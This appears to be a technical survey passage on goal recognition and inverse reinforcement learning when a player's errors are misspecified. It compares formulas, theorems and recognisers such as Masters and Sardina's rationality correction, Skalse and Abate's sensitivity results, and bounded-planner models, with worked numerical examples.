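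### Two formulas for comparing plans

In cost-based recognition, a goal is likely if the observed moves cost little extra for a player who has that goal. Ramírez and Geffner measure this with two plans for each goal: the cheapest plan that includes all the observed moves, and the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them. The cost difference D is the first cost minus the second, and the posterior is

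P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) / (1 + exp(β × D)).

At the fork in the road from the first section, D after a left turn is −2 for destination A (10 minus 12) and 4 for B (14 minus 10). With β at 1, the formula gives scores of 0.88 and 0.02, the same as the softmax probabilities found earlier. They match because the formula is the softmax rule applied to a choice between two plans, the best one with the observed moves and the best one without them.

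Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, use a simpler ratio:

P(goal | moves) ∝ cheapest cost from the start / cheapest cost through the observed moves.

A player on an optimal route to a goal scores 1 for that goal, and detours lower the score. At the fork, A scores 10/10 and B scores 10/14, so the posterior for A is only 0.58, compared with 0.98 under the first formula. The ratio's inventors chose it because it matched human judgements best among three candidates, and it has no theoretical derivation.

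Vered and Kaminka preferred the ratio because they wanted to follow a robot or vehicle through open space and update the answer after every observation. Under the first formula, each new observation changes both plans for every goal, so three goals and 20 observations require 120 runs of the planning software. The ratio needs at most 63, because the optimal plan from the start to each goal never changes. Planning software for continuous space also could not find a route that avoids part of an observed path. For movement on a map, Masters and Sardina showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019) that a simpler version of the first formula takes less than half the time and gives identical results in all but one set of conditions.

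To save more time, Vered and Kaminka's program can permanently drop a goal once the player turns too far away from it, with a limit of 120 degrees in their tests. They warn that the program can't recover from dropping the right goal. A player who briefly walks the wrong way can therefore make it rule out the true goal, just as a single mistake does when a recogniser assumes strictly optimal play.

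### Pointless moves that raise confidence

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, tested what both formulas do when a player wanders. They first had to define bad play without knowing the player's goal. For example, a cook may be planning to make fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for two of these dishes, but it may be sensible because the cook could be making the third. Heating the oven helps with none of them, so it is a mistake whichever dish the cook has in mind.

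Their definition compares two sequences of observed moves. One is strictly less rational than the other if, for every goal, the lowest-cost plan from start to goal that includes its moves has a higher cost. It is uniformly less rational if the extra cost is also the same for every goal. The simplest case is walking in a circle back to the same spot. Such moves give no reason to favour one goal over another, so a recogniser should not become more confident after seeing them.

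Masters and Sardina proved that the first formula does the opposite. If one goal is already the most likely, replacing the observed moves with uniformly less rational ones always raises its probability.

In their example, a walker crosses a grid with three possible destinations. The walker follows an optimal route towards the first as far as a point v, then repeatedly walks a loop back to v. Their published probabilities imply that each loop takes about 17.7 steps, and that D on first reaching v is 0 for the first goal, 4.1 for the second and 8.8 for the third. With β at 0.1, the scores before rescaling are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.29. One loop adds 17.7 to each D, so the scores fall to 0.146, 0.102 and 0.066.

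All three scores have fallen, but the first is now 1.44 times the second instead of 1.26 times, because of the 1 in the denominator. When D is small, the 1 makes up much of the denominator and keeps the ratio between the scores close to 1. As D grows, the 1 matters less and the ratio rises towards about 1.51. The loops therefore make the formula favour the first more strongly, even though they add no evidence.

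The ratio formula has a different problem. Masters and Sardina proved that if uniformly less rational moves waste enough effort, a goal further from the start always becomes more likely than a nearer one. Each goal's score is its distance from the start divided by the sum of that distance and the waste. When the waste is very large, the denominators are almost equal, so the further goal scores higher because its numerator is larger.

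A walker who only circles the starting point shows this most clearly. The three goals are about 12.1, 10 and 9.1 steps away. The formula starts by giving each goal a probability of one third, but after two loops the furthest goal's probability has risen to 0.37. If the walker circled forever, the probabilities would settle at about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, in proportion to the distances.

Zigzagging causes trouble as well as looping. In a second example, the walker reaches v and then zigzags through four more points, w, x, y and z. With β at 1, the first formula gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 at w, then gives the first goal more than 0.99 at y, half a dozen steps later. A user who acted on either answer would have had no warning that the walker was behaving erratically. The ratio formula is less decisive but tends to favour the furthest goal. It still ranks that goal first at z, where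 the first formula ranks the third goal first.

### Measuring how badly someone plays

Masters and Sardina's remedy begins with a measure of the player's rationality. For each goal, they divide the lowest cost of reaching it from the start by the lowest cost of reaching it through the observed moves, as in the ratio formula, and then take the highest result. The measure is 1 if the moves are optimal for at least one goal, and it falls towards zero only when they are wasteful for every goal.

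Their corrected formula sets β from this measure and removes the 1 from the denominator:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × D), where β = (rationality measure)^γ.

The constant γ sets how fast confidence falls, and their examples use γ = 2. On first reaching v, the walker has a rationality measure of 1, so β is 1 and the first goal gets 0.98. After one loop, the cheapest route to the first goal through the observed steps costs 29.7 instead of 12.1. The measure drops to 0.41 and β to 0.16, which lowers the first goal's probability to 0.58. The table shows that probability at several visits to v:

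| Visit to v | First formula, β = 1 | First formula, β = 0.1 | Ratio formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 2nd | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 3rd | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 10th | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Removing the 1 only stops the false rise in confidence. If β stayed fixed, the loops would cancel out and the probabilities would not change. The probabilities fall because the formula treats the loops as evidence that the player's β is low, and a low-β player's moves are weaker evidence about any goal.

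On the zigzag, the corrected formula gives the third goal a probability of 0.63 at w and the first goal 0.60 at y. By z, the most and least likely goals are only 0.07 apart, compared with 0.58 under the original formula. Masters and Sardina suggest that a sharp fall in confidence could also alert the user to deception. They cite research by Jian and colleagues in which people who drew paths to deceive typically chose extremely wasteful ones, such as spirals and zigzags.

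Added waste is certain to lower the recogniser's confidence only when it is the same for every goal. Masters and Sardina state more broadly, as a theorem, that the probabilities move closer together whenever play becomes strictly less rational, but the zigzag is a counterexample. From x to y, the cost through the observed steps rises for all three goals, yet the leading goal's probability rises from 0.39 to 0.60. This is reasonable, because the walker has moved towards that goal and away from the others.

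### What lower confidence cannot fix

Masters and Sardina prove that their corrected formula ranks the goals in the same order as the original, and they count this as an advantage. But if a player's habitual mistakes lead the original formula to rank the wrong goal first, the corrected formula will do the same.

The measure also fails to detect mistakes that look like good play for another goal. Suppose a chess recogniser has two candidate goals, winning and deliberately losing, and the player moves into a forced loss that is too far ahead for them to see. Every move was efficient for somebody who wanted to lose, so the rationality measure is 1 and the formula assigns full confidence to the goal of losing.

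When the measure does fall, the fall doesn't show the cause. A walker who always goes the long way round a harmless monster gets the same lower β as one who wanders at random. Someone who knew about the fear could predict the detour, and might even become more certain of the goal on seeing it, but the formula only uses the detour to give the player's moves less weight as evidence.

Once β falls, it can't rise again, even if the player recovers and walks straight to a goal, because observed steps can't be undone and the cost through them never falls. Masters and Sardina leave this problem for later work. The unit of cost still matters, because D, unlike β, is not a ratio. If the grid's costs were counted in half-steps, the walker's single loop would lower the first goal's probability to 0.76 instead of 0.58.

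### Inferring preferences instead of goals

The same problems arise in inverse reinforcement learning, where a recogniser has no short list of goals and tries to infer everything the player values. The recogniser observes the player's policy, meaning how often they take each action in each situation, and looks for a reward function, which assigns points to every step the player could take. To do so it needs an error model, which is misspecified if it does not match how the player really chooses.

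Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches are harmless. They assumed unlimited data, so that a wrong answer could only come from a wrong model. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the inferred rewards to imply the same best policies as the true rewards, while the stronger requires both sets of rewards to rank all possible policies in the same order.

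| Assumed error model | Correct best policies | Correct ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal play | Only if the player really is optimal | Not guaranteed even then |
| Softmax rule | If the player's best actions are also their most frequent ones | If nothing but β is wrong |

The softmax rule therefore tolerates much more error than the assumption of optimal play. Suppose a player has three moves worth 10, 9 and 0 points, and chooses the best nine times in ten and each of the others one time in twenty. A softmax recogniser correctly infers that the first move is best. But it also infers that the other two are equally good, so it would have no basis for recommending the 9-point move over the 0-point move if the first became unavailable.

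The recogniser's choice of β made a large difference at the fork because there was only one observation, and β determines how strong that evidence is. With unlimited data, a wrong β multiplies all the inferred differences in value by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

However, this requires the player to have the same β in every situation, and Zhu and colleagues found that noise varied from game to game. If a player chooses erratically in a hard position, a recogniser with a fixed β will infer that the player hardly cared which action they chose. It will still infer the best policies correctly, as long as the best action remains the most frequent one in every position.

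Systematic errors can violate even that condition. In the earlier example of short look-ahead, the player chose the losing move 98% of the time. A softmax recogniser would infer that the player valued the losing move more, and further data would only strengthen that inference.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to mistakes about the player's discount rate (how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later) or about what the player expects each action to lead to. In a game, those expectations include the opponent's replies. Skalse and Abate thought at the time that small mistakes would presumably lead to small errors.

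### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small mistakes about the discount rate or the consequences of actions can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the mistake, the inferred rewards can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true ones.

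The reason is that some rewards cancel out only at one exact discount rate. Suppose a player gains 900 points on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900, so the visit is worth nothing. A recogniser that assumes 0.90 can add this pair of rewards to any reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts, so it cannot tell from any amount of data whether the pair belongs there. If the player's true rate is 0.91, each visit loses them 10 points, which may be more than anything else in the game is worth. A larger pair of rewards would cause the same loss with an even smaller error in the rate.

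Mistakes about consequences have a similar effect. If a move has two equally likely results, adding 1,000 points to the first and subtracting 1,000 from the second doesn't change the move's average value. But a player who believes the first has a 51% chance and the second 49% will think the change adds 20 points.

Rewards like these are strange, and there may be good reason to exclude them from a recogniser. Skalse and Abate note in their earlier paper that a wrong discount rate does no harm if only one step in the game carries a reward. A recogniser that chooses between a few possible outcomes at the end of a board game excludes rewards that cancel along the way, so it may avoid this problem. It is still hard to make sure that the player's true preferences are among those it includes.

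Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, a player who values A at 0.02 points more than B chooses A 50.5% of the time, and a player with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. A tiny mistake about how players choose, or an estimate from too few games, is enough to make a recogniser confuse the two. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, this is the largest possible error, because the two players rank everything in opposite orders. Neither player cares much whether they get A or B, though, so the measure can overstate the practical harm.

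Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a recogniser can infer badly wrong preferences even when a player's behaviour is very close to the assumed model. Such a player exists for any game with continuous actions and any set of observed actions.

In one example, a player picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden preference, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high numbers give a higher reward. The recogniser assumes softmax choice, and the real player follows that rule unless their preference is extremely close to 0. In that case, they favour numbers extremely close to one particular value, here 1, by an extra factor of a billion. The recogniser sees the player choose 1 and infers a preference near 1, when the true preference is near 0.

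This player is very contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The range of favoured numbers must be so narrow that the player seldom picks from it, because otherwise their behaviour would no longer be close to the model. If the range is a trillionth wide, the player picks from it less than once in a thousand choices. The recogniser goes wrong only because the choice it observes in the example is one of these rare ones.

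Hong and colleagues consider their positive result more important. If the player's choices meet a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most a constant times the error in the model of the player, so improving the model lowers that limit. Roughly, the condition means that once an action starts to lose appeal as a preference grows stronger, it never regains appeal as the preference grows further. The condition can fail in simple cases, such as a small grid they describe where going up is the best move when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

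Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Ten participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the recogniser had to infer where the pad was. Participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A recogniser that assumed near-perfect flying made large errors. The errors shrank steadily as the researchers blended more of the participants' actual behaviour into its model.

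That is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The recogniser had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model by moving it directly towards behaviour they had already recorded. Someone who doesn't know what mistakes players make can't be sure that a change to the model is an improvement.

Skalse and Abate criticise the theory behind the positive result. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also measure error by the squared difference between the numbers that describe the rewards, and two reward functions can be very close by that measure yet rank all policies in opposite orders. The objection matters less for Lunar Lander, where the number is the position of the landing pad, so a small error means the inferred position is close to the real one.

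The two pairs of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that no general guarantee exists, while Hong and colleagues show that errors can stay proportionate in some ordinary cases. A later, longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that misspecification can never realistically be eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A simple board game may be such a domain.

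### Mistakes that reveal more than good play

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm done by different kinds of mistake. They used simulated players because nobody knows a real person's preferences well enough to check inferences about them. Each player had a bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. A recogniser inferred the player's preferences using either the correct model of the player's errors or the softmax rule.

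When a player had a systematic bias, the softmax recogniser's answers could be worse than its prior. Chan and colleagues scored each answer by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, so lower scores are better. With two equally likely goals, the prior scores 0.69, while a recogniser that gives the true goal a probability of only 0.02 scores 3.9. Treating a bias as noise produces such confident errors because the model assumes that mistakes average out, but a bias pushes them all in the same direction.

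One simulated player on a grid looked only four steps ahead, so it missed a large distant reward and went to a small one nearby. The softmax recogniser assumed that the player knew about both rewards, and inferred that the nearby one was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

When the recogniser had the correct error model, biased players often revealed more about their preferences than optimal ones did. Chan and colleagues give a simple proof that this is possible. In their example, a player repeatedly chooses between one action worth some positive whole number of points and another worth nothing. An optimal player always takes the first action, so their choices never show how much it is worth. A softmax player with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 point, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. After enough choices, the recogniser can work out the value from how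 often the player makes a mistake.

This works only if the recogniser knows β, because doubling β has exactly the same effect on the player's choices as doubling the value. A later section covers whether behaviour alone can settle such questions.

Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars and had one of four levels of concern for keeping up speed. When the drivers planned seven steps ahead, all four merged similarly. When they planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. On the same logarithmic scale, learning a driver's exact level of concern would be worth 1.39. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gained 0.70 of this, and watching one who planned seven steps ahead gained 0.004.

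An error model can help even if it is imperfect. In many of the simulations, a recogniser that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one using the softmax rule. Chan and colleagues also tried two forms of short-sightedness, one where the player ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps and one where future rewards steadily lose value. A recogniser that mistook either form for the other still did better than one that treated the errors as noise. These simulations suggest that a wrong discount rate is often not disastrous, although Skalse and Abate's theorems show that it can be in the worst case.

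A recogniser can also learn from examples how people err, without anyone identifying the bias first. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples that paired the two. It scored close to the maximum on an existing test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour. The method needs examples with known rewards, though a limited number is enough on some tasks. New players must also make the same kinds of mistakes as the players in those examples.

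## Recognisers that model the player's mistakes

A recogniser that has a model of how a player errs can use the player's mistakes to infer their goal. Usually, though, it has to learn that model from the same moves it uses to infer the goal. Researchers have tried to address this problem by estimating how noisy the player is, by simulating a player with limited planning ability, and by learning from examples how people pursue each goal.

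### Inferring the noise and the goal together

Suppose the player at the fork plays three rounds with the same goal and goes left, right and left. At least one of these moves was a mistake, whichever goal the player has. A recogniser that fixes β at 1 gives A a posterior probability of 0.997, because one mistake by a player heading for A is far more likely than two by a player heading for B.

Now suppose the recogniser thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2. It has four hypotheses instead of two, and each starts with a probability of one quarter. For each one, it multiplies the probabilities of the three moves, then rescales the products:

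| Goal | β | P(left) | P(right) | P(left, right, left) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.305 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.475 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.066 | 0.219 |

The two rows for A add up to 0.78, and the two rows for β = 0.2 add up to 0.69. The mixed moves suggest that the player is erratic, and an erratic player could easily make two mistakes on the way to B.

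This recogniser can also revise its estimate of the noise. If the player goes left in the next five rounds, the probability that β is 1 rises from 0.31 to 0.81, and the probability of A returns to 0.997. β could never recover from a run of bad moves under Masters and Sardina's correction.

The extra computation is small because the recogniser calculates each move's value once per goal and reuses it for every β. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a robot that updates its belief about β after each step a person takes. About ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, worked significantly better than one fixed value.

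In one of the robot's test cases, a person changes course to avoid a spill on the floor. If the robot models only where the person is heading, its estimate of β falls, although the person isn't being erratic. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore treats β as the robot's confidence that at least one of its candidate goals can explain the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses β to test whether the right goal is missing from the robot's list. The robot keeps a joint belief about the goal and β, and if the most probable β is very low under every candidate goal, it infers that the right goal is probably missing.

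That test can't distinguish an erratic player from one whose goal the recogniser doesn't include. A player at the fork who wants to explore both roads might also go left, right and left.

### Measuring the noise beforehand

A recogniser can avoid some of this ambiguity by first watching the player pursue a known goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β this way from 20 responses by each simulated player, then used it to infer what the player valued in a new task. When players were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming that β was 1, and about as well as knowing the true β.

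Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. At the fork, a player who wants A turns right with probability 0.12 if β is 1 but only 0.002 if β is 3, so one slip can make the recogniser almost rule out A. Setting β too low mostly slows the recogniser down, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low value when there is no good estimate.

Fitting β helped with only some of the systematic errors tested. It helped when players were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most extreme rewards, but not when they were too optimistic about their chances. For optimistic players, the best-fitting β changed greatly from one set of rewards to another, so measuring it on a known task did little to predict its value on the next. Even where fitting helped, a recogniser given the player's actual bias often did much better.

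Only seven people took part in the experiment with real players. Each demonstrated routes on a grid with deliberately slippery controls, and also chose between pairs of finished routes. Fitting β improved what the recogniser learned from the demonstrations, but made little difference to what it learned from the choices, where people made few mistakes.

A player may also make consistent mistakes because they misjudge what is valuable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each player two separate parameters, β for random choice and an error term for misjudging the rewards. All the players share the same true rewards, so a recogniser can compare them and detect a bias in one player's choices. The comparison presumably won't reveal a bias that all the players share.

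### A player who plans a little at a time

A single β can't describe a player who carefully carries out a bad plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a recogniser, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, that simulates such a player. One test game is a maze with three gems behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so a player who uses a key in the wrong place may never reach the gem they want.

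The simulated player first draws a random search budget, the number of positions they will examine before acting. The average is about 38 with the settings used in the main tests. The search favours positions that seem to lie on a short route to the gem, with some randomness. When the budget runs out, the player adopts a partial plan, which is the path to the last position the search selected. That position usually looks promising. The player follows the plan to the end, then draws a new budget and plans again. They also replan if something unexpected happens.

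The recogniser runs many copies of this player at once. Each copy is a hypothesis that combines a goal with a partial plan, and has a weight:

1. Before the first move, the recogniser creates several hypotheses for each gem and gives them all the same weight.
2. After each move, it checks which hypotheses have come to the end of their plans. It extends those by drawing a new budget and searching from the current position.
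3. It multiplies each weight by the probability of what it observed under that hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicted a different move loses most of its weight.
4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it can replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. It can also try new goals, or redo a plan from the point where its predictions went wrong.

The posterior for a gem is its hypotheses' share of the total weight.

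In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, the player wants the blue gem and should collect two more keys first. Instead, the player picks up one key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first of the doors to the blue gem. The player is now closer to the blue gem but can no longer reach it.

A recogniser that compares the costs of complete plans gives the true goal a probability of zero, because no plan that includes these moves ends at the blue gem. But the simulated player often makes this mistake, because the square behind the door is nearer to the gem and a short search doesn't reveal that another key is needed. Suppose a recogniser that models such mistakes has ten hypotheses for each gem, and the player's plan includes opening this door in six of the hypotheses for blue, one for yellow and none for red. If the other hypotheses lose all their weight, the posterior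 for blue is 6/7, or 0.86. In the actual test, the recogniser ruled out red when the player ignored its door, and settled on blue when the player unlocked the other door.

### How well the simulated planner works

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their recogniser with one that used the softmax rule. They generated both efficient and inefficient routes through the maze, and counted how often each recogniser ranked the true goal first:

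| Share of the route seen | Simulated planner | Softmax | Softmax, given the route in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 74% | 33% | 44% |
| Half | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Three quarters | 74% | 33% | 80% |

The 33% is the accuracy of guessing among three goals. The softmax recogniser requires the value of every move in every position, and 250,000 rounds of calculation weren't enough to compute these values. The last column comes from a version that concentrated its calculations on positions along the route the player was going to take. That version couldn't be used during a real game, because the route isn't known in advance, but it shows that much of the simulated planner's advantage came from needing less computation. With usable values and most of the route observed, the softmax recogniser ranked the true goal first slightly more often than the simulated planner did.

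Turning back still has different implications under the two models. Under the softmax rule, a player chooses each step separately and may undo the last one by chance, so turning back is fairly weak evidence of the player's intentions. The simulated planner normally carries out its plan, so a reversal suggests that the player has found a reason to replan.

The comparison also favoured the simulated planner because the same planning model had produced the inefficient routes. A fairer test used 30 routes from each of five people. After seeing three quarters of a route, the recogniser ranked the true goal first 79% of the time. In a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it did so 73% of the time. Five people is a small sample, but their planning was evidently similar enough to the model's for the recogniser to work.

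*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of mistake to this type of model, besides those caused by a short search. The simulated player can confuse the goal with a similar outcome, or intend one action and carry out another. When someone spells the wrong word with blocks, a recogniser can then estimate how likely it is that they had the wrong word in mind, planned badly or picked up the wrong block.

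### Estimating how long a player searches

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of search budgets by hand. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate it from each player's moves. In their example, a player in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the path to the orange star is easy to find, the player takes it. In a second maze, the path is equally long but harder to find, and the player settles for the blue star. The softmax rule predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, because it depends on how good a move is, not on how hard it is to find.

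In this model, the player draws a search budget before each move, searches until it runs out, and then chooses. The recogniser can't see the budget, so it averages the probability of the move over all possible budgets. It needs only one search, to the largest budget, because a search 20 steps deep goes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, and the recogniser can record which move looked best at each depth.

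Jacob and colleagues tested this on five simulated players who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The recogniser had to learn both how far each player searched and how much the players valued each exit. It predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for the softmax rule. It also recovered the search depths almost perfectly, while the fitted values of β showed no significant differences between the players. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the exits' values, which would make the players' preferences harder to infer than their search depths, even with the right kind of planner.

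For chess, they assumed that everyone wanted to win and estimated only the budgets. They trained a network on about six million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then used it to guide a search. The results for players grouped by rating were close:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 42.06% |
| Search with the same budget for everyone | 43.64% |
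| Search with a fitted exploration setting | 43.77% |
| Search with fitted budgets | 44.17% |

The exploration setting controls how far the search departs from the network's first suggestions. Fitting budgets instead of this setting gives four more correct predictions per thousand moves. Search made the first Maia less accurate, but it may have helped here because this model still favours moves that people often play.

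The budgets were more informative than the small gain suggests, because they increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In a communication game where one person describes a colour and another picks it out, fitting budgets was about as accurate as fitting β.

A player's foresight can also vary within a game. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a highway. They trained several planners that used the same rewards but summed them over different numbers of steps. Another network then learned how much to weight each planner in each situation.

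On road layouts kept out of training, Kim and colleagues' method predicted human players' moves with 64.7% accuracy in the pedestrian game and 71.8% in the driving game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes people consider all future steps. The gain is substantial, but a mixture of several planners would probably fit better than one planner even if foresight weren't the reason. The method also inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard method, so the experiment shows an improvement in predicting moves but not in working out what the players wanted.

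### Players who overlook or forget things

The four-in-a-row model treats overlooked patterns as random lapses, but some people overlook the same kind of thing every time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others didn't exist. The driver tends to notice objects that matter for the plan, but also has habits, such as watching for traffic cones or ignoring ice. The recogniser estimates which habits best explain the driver's routes, averaging over the different sets of objects the driver might have noticed.

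In one test, a simulated driver tended to ignore ice, on which the car sometimes slips sideways. An observer might conclude that the driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues let a standard recogniser explain the routes that way, by adding a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust β, as well as the rate of random moves and how much the driver cared about the future.

Even the best explanation it found didn't match the simulated driver's behaviour. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Someone who likes ice and knows it is slippery will presumably plan for a slip, unlike someone who hasn't noticed the ice.

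Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes taken from real roads. They could reliably recover a driver's habits from 80 short drives, about 12 minutes in total. In their simpler driving game, a habit of ignoring parked cars was hard to detect, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits.

Forgetting also produces behaviour that looks pointless to an observer. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated players in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm is correct, and at each step the player may forget having seen it. Players with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. Those with a 40% chance of forgetting stayed longer to look, and those with a 70% chance sometimes turned back to check again. Players who always forgot at once didn't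 look and just guessed.

The recogniser considers various rates of forgetting and, for each rate, what the player might remember at that moment. After 45 steps, the error in its estimate of the rate had fallen by 90%. The recogniser took longer to tell similar rates apart, because players with a 40% and a 60% chance of forgetting often behave alike.

Both studies used simulated players and gave the recogniser each player's goal. They show that a recogniser can infer a specific weakness when the goal is known. Inferring the goal and the weakness together is harder, because a player who returns to the bottom room might have forgotten the object or might have another reason to go there.

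### Learning from examples of each goal

A recogniser trained on examples of people pursuing each goal doesn't need a theory of why they make mistakes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate network for each candidate goal on routes taken by players who had that goal. The recogniser then compares a new player's moves with each network's predictions and chooses the goal whose network predicts them most closely.

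One example is a person who walks either to work or to a grocery store. Two routes to the store are equally short, but this person always takes the one through a park to the north. If the person sets off east, a recogniser that assumes only efficient walking can't tell which destination they are heading for. A recogniser with data on the person's earlier walks can infer that they are probably going to work.

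Elhadad and colleagues recreated this habit on a small grid with two goals. They compared their recogniser, GRAIL, with one that had learned efficient routes by trial and error. They scored both by F1, which combines how often a recogniser is right when it names a goal with how often it names that goal when it is the true one. A perfect score is 1. After seeing 20–40% of each route, GRAIL scored 1 and the other recogniser scored about 0.3 to 0.5, which is close to chance.

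The simulated player in this test always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so anyone who knew this habit could identify the goal from the start of the route. A real person's goal would be harder to identify if they had only a mild preference for the park.

In a second test, the player took a direct route but made unnecessary turns to the left and right before each action. The table gives F1 scores for this player and for one who made no mistakes. The GRAIL version shown simply learns to copy the example moves:

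| Goals | Share of route seen | Extra turns: GRAIL | Extra turns: baseline | No mistakes: GRAIL | No mistakes: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Learning from flawed examples helped a great deal when there were six goals and 30% of the route was visible, but made little difference with two goals. Two other versions of GRAIL, which learn from examples in more elaborate ways, did worse than the baseline at every two-goal setting with the extra turns.

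When the player made no mistakes, the copying version did worse than the baseline in every setting. It had only seven examples per goal, while the baseline had practised extensively on the grid. A recogniser that learns from a few examples can therefore lose accuracy if the player is efficient.

Elhadad and colleagues constructed all of these mistakes themselves, and tested GRAIL on players who made the same mistakes as those in the examples. Unlike spinning round before every step, human errors change with the position, the time left and what the player has learned, so these results don't show how well GRAIL would recognise human goals. GRAIL also always chooses a goal from its list, and its scores aren't probabilities, so its output doesn't show how likely the chosen goal is to be correct.

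### What each approach costs

Fitting β needs the least data, and a recogniser can start with only a range of plausible values. Richer models need more evidence, and some games provide very little. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated players who click to uncover hidden payoffs before choosing a path. Some layouts revealed how far ahead a player was planning, though none was best by every measure. In other layouts, players with different limits behaved almost identically.

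A recogniser that learns from examples needs data for every goal, with each example labelled with what the player wanted. Seven routes were enough on the small grid, but GRAIL used 150 examples for each goal when the player was a simulated robot arm. To recognise the parent who is letting a child win at chess, this kind of recogniser would need a collection of games that players lost on purpose.

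Copying players' behaviour takes less computation during the game than simulating a planner. The copying version of GRAIL trained in about five seconds per goal on the grid, compared with 300 for the baseline, and then needed no planning to judge a new route. In the maze with the gems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' recogniser, which simulates a planner, took an average of 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the softmax recogniser. In a computer-security game with 20 possible goals, it took more than six minutes to start. Kim and colleagues trained four planners for each game, where the standard method trains one. Dubey and colleagues warn that the computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

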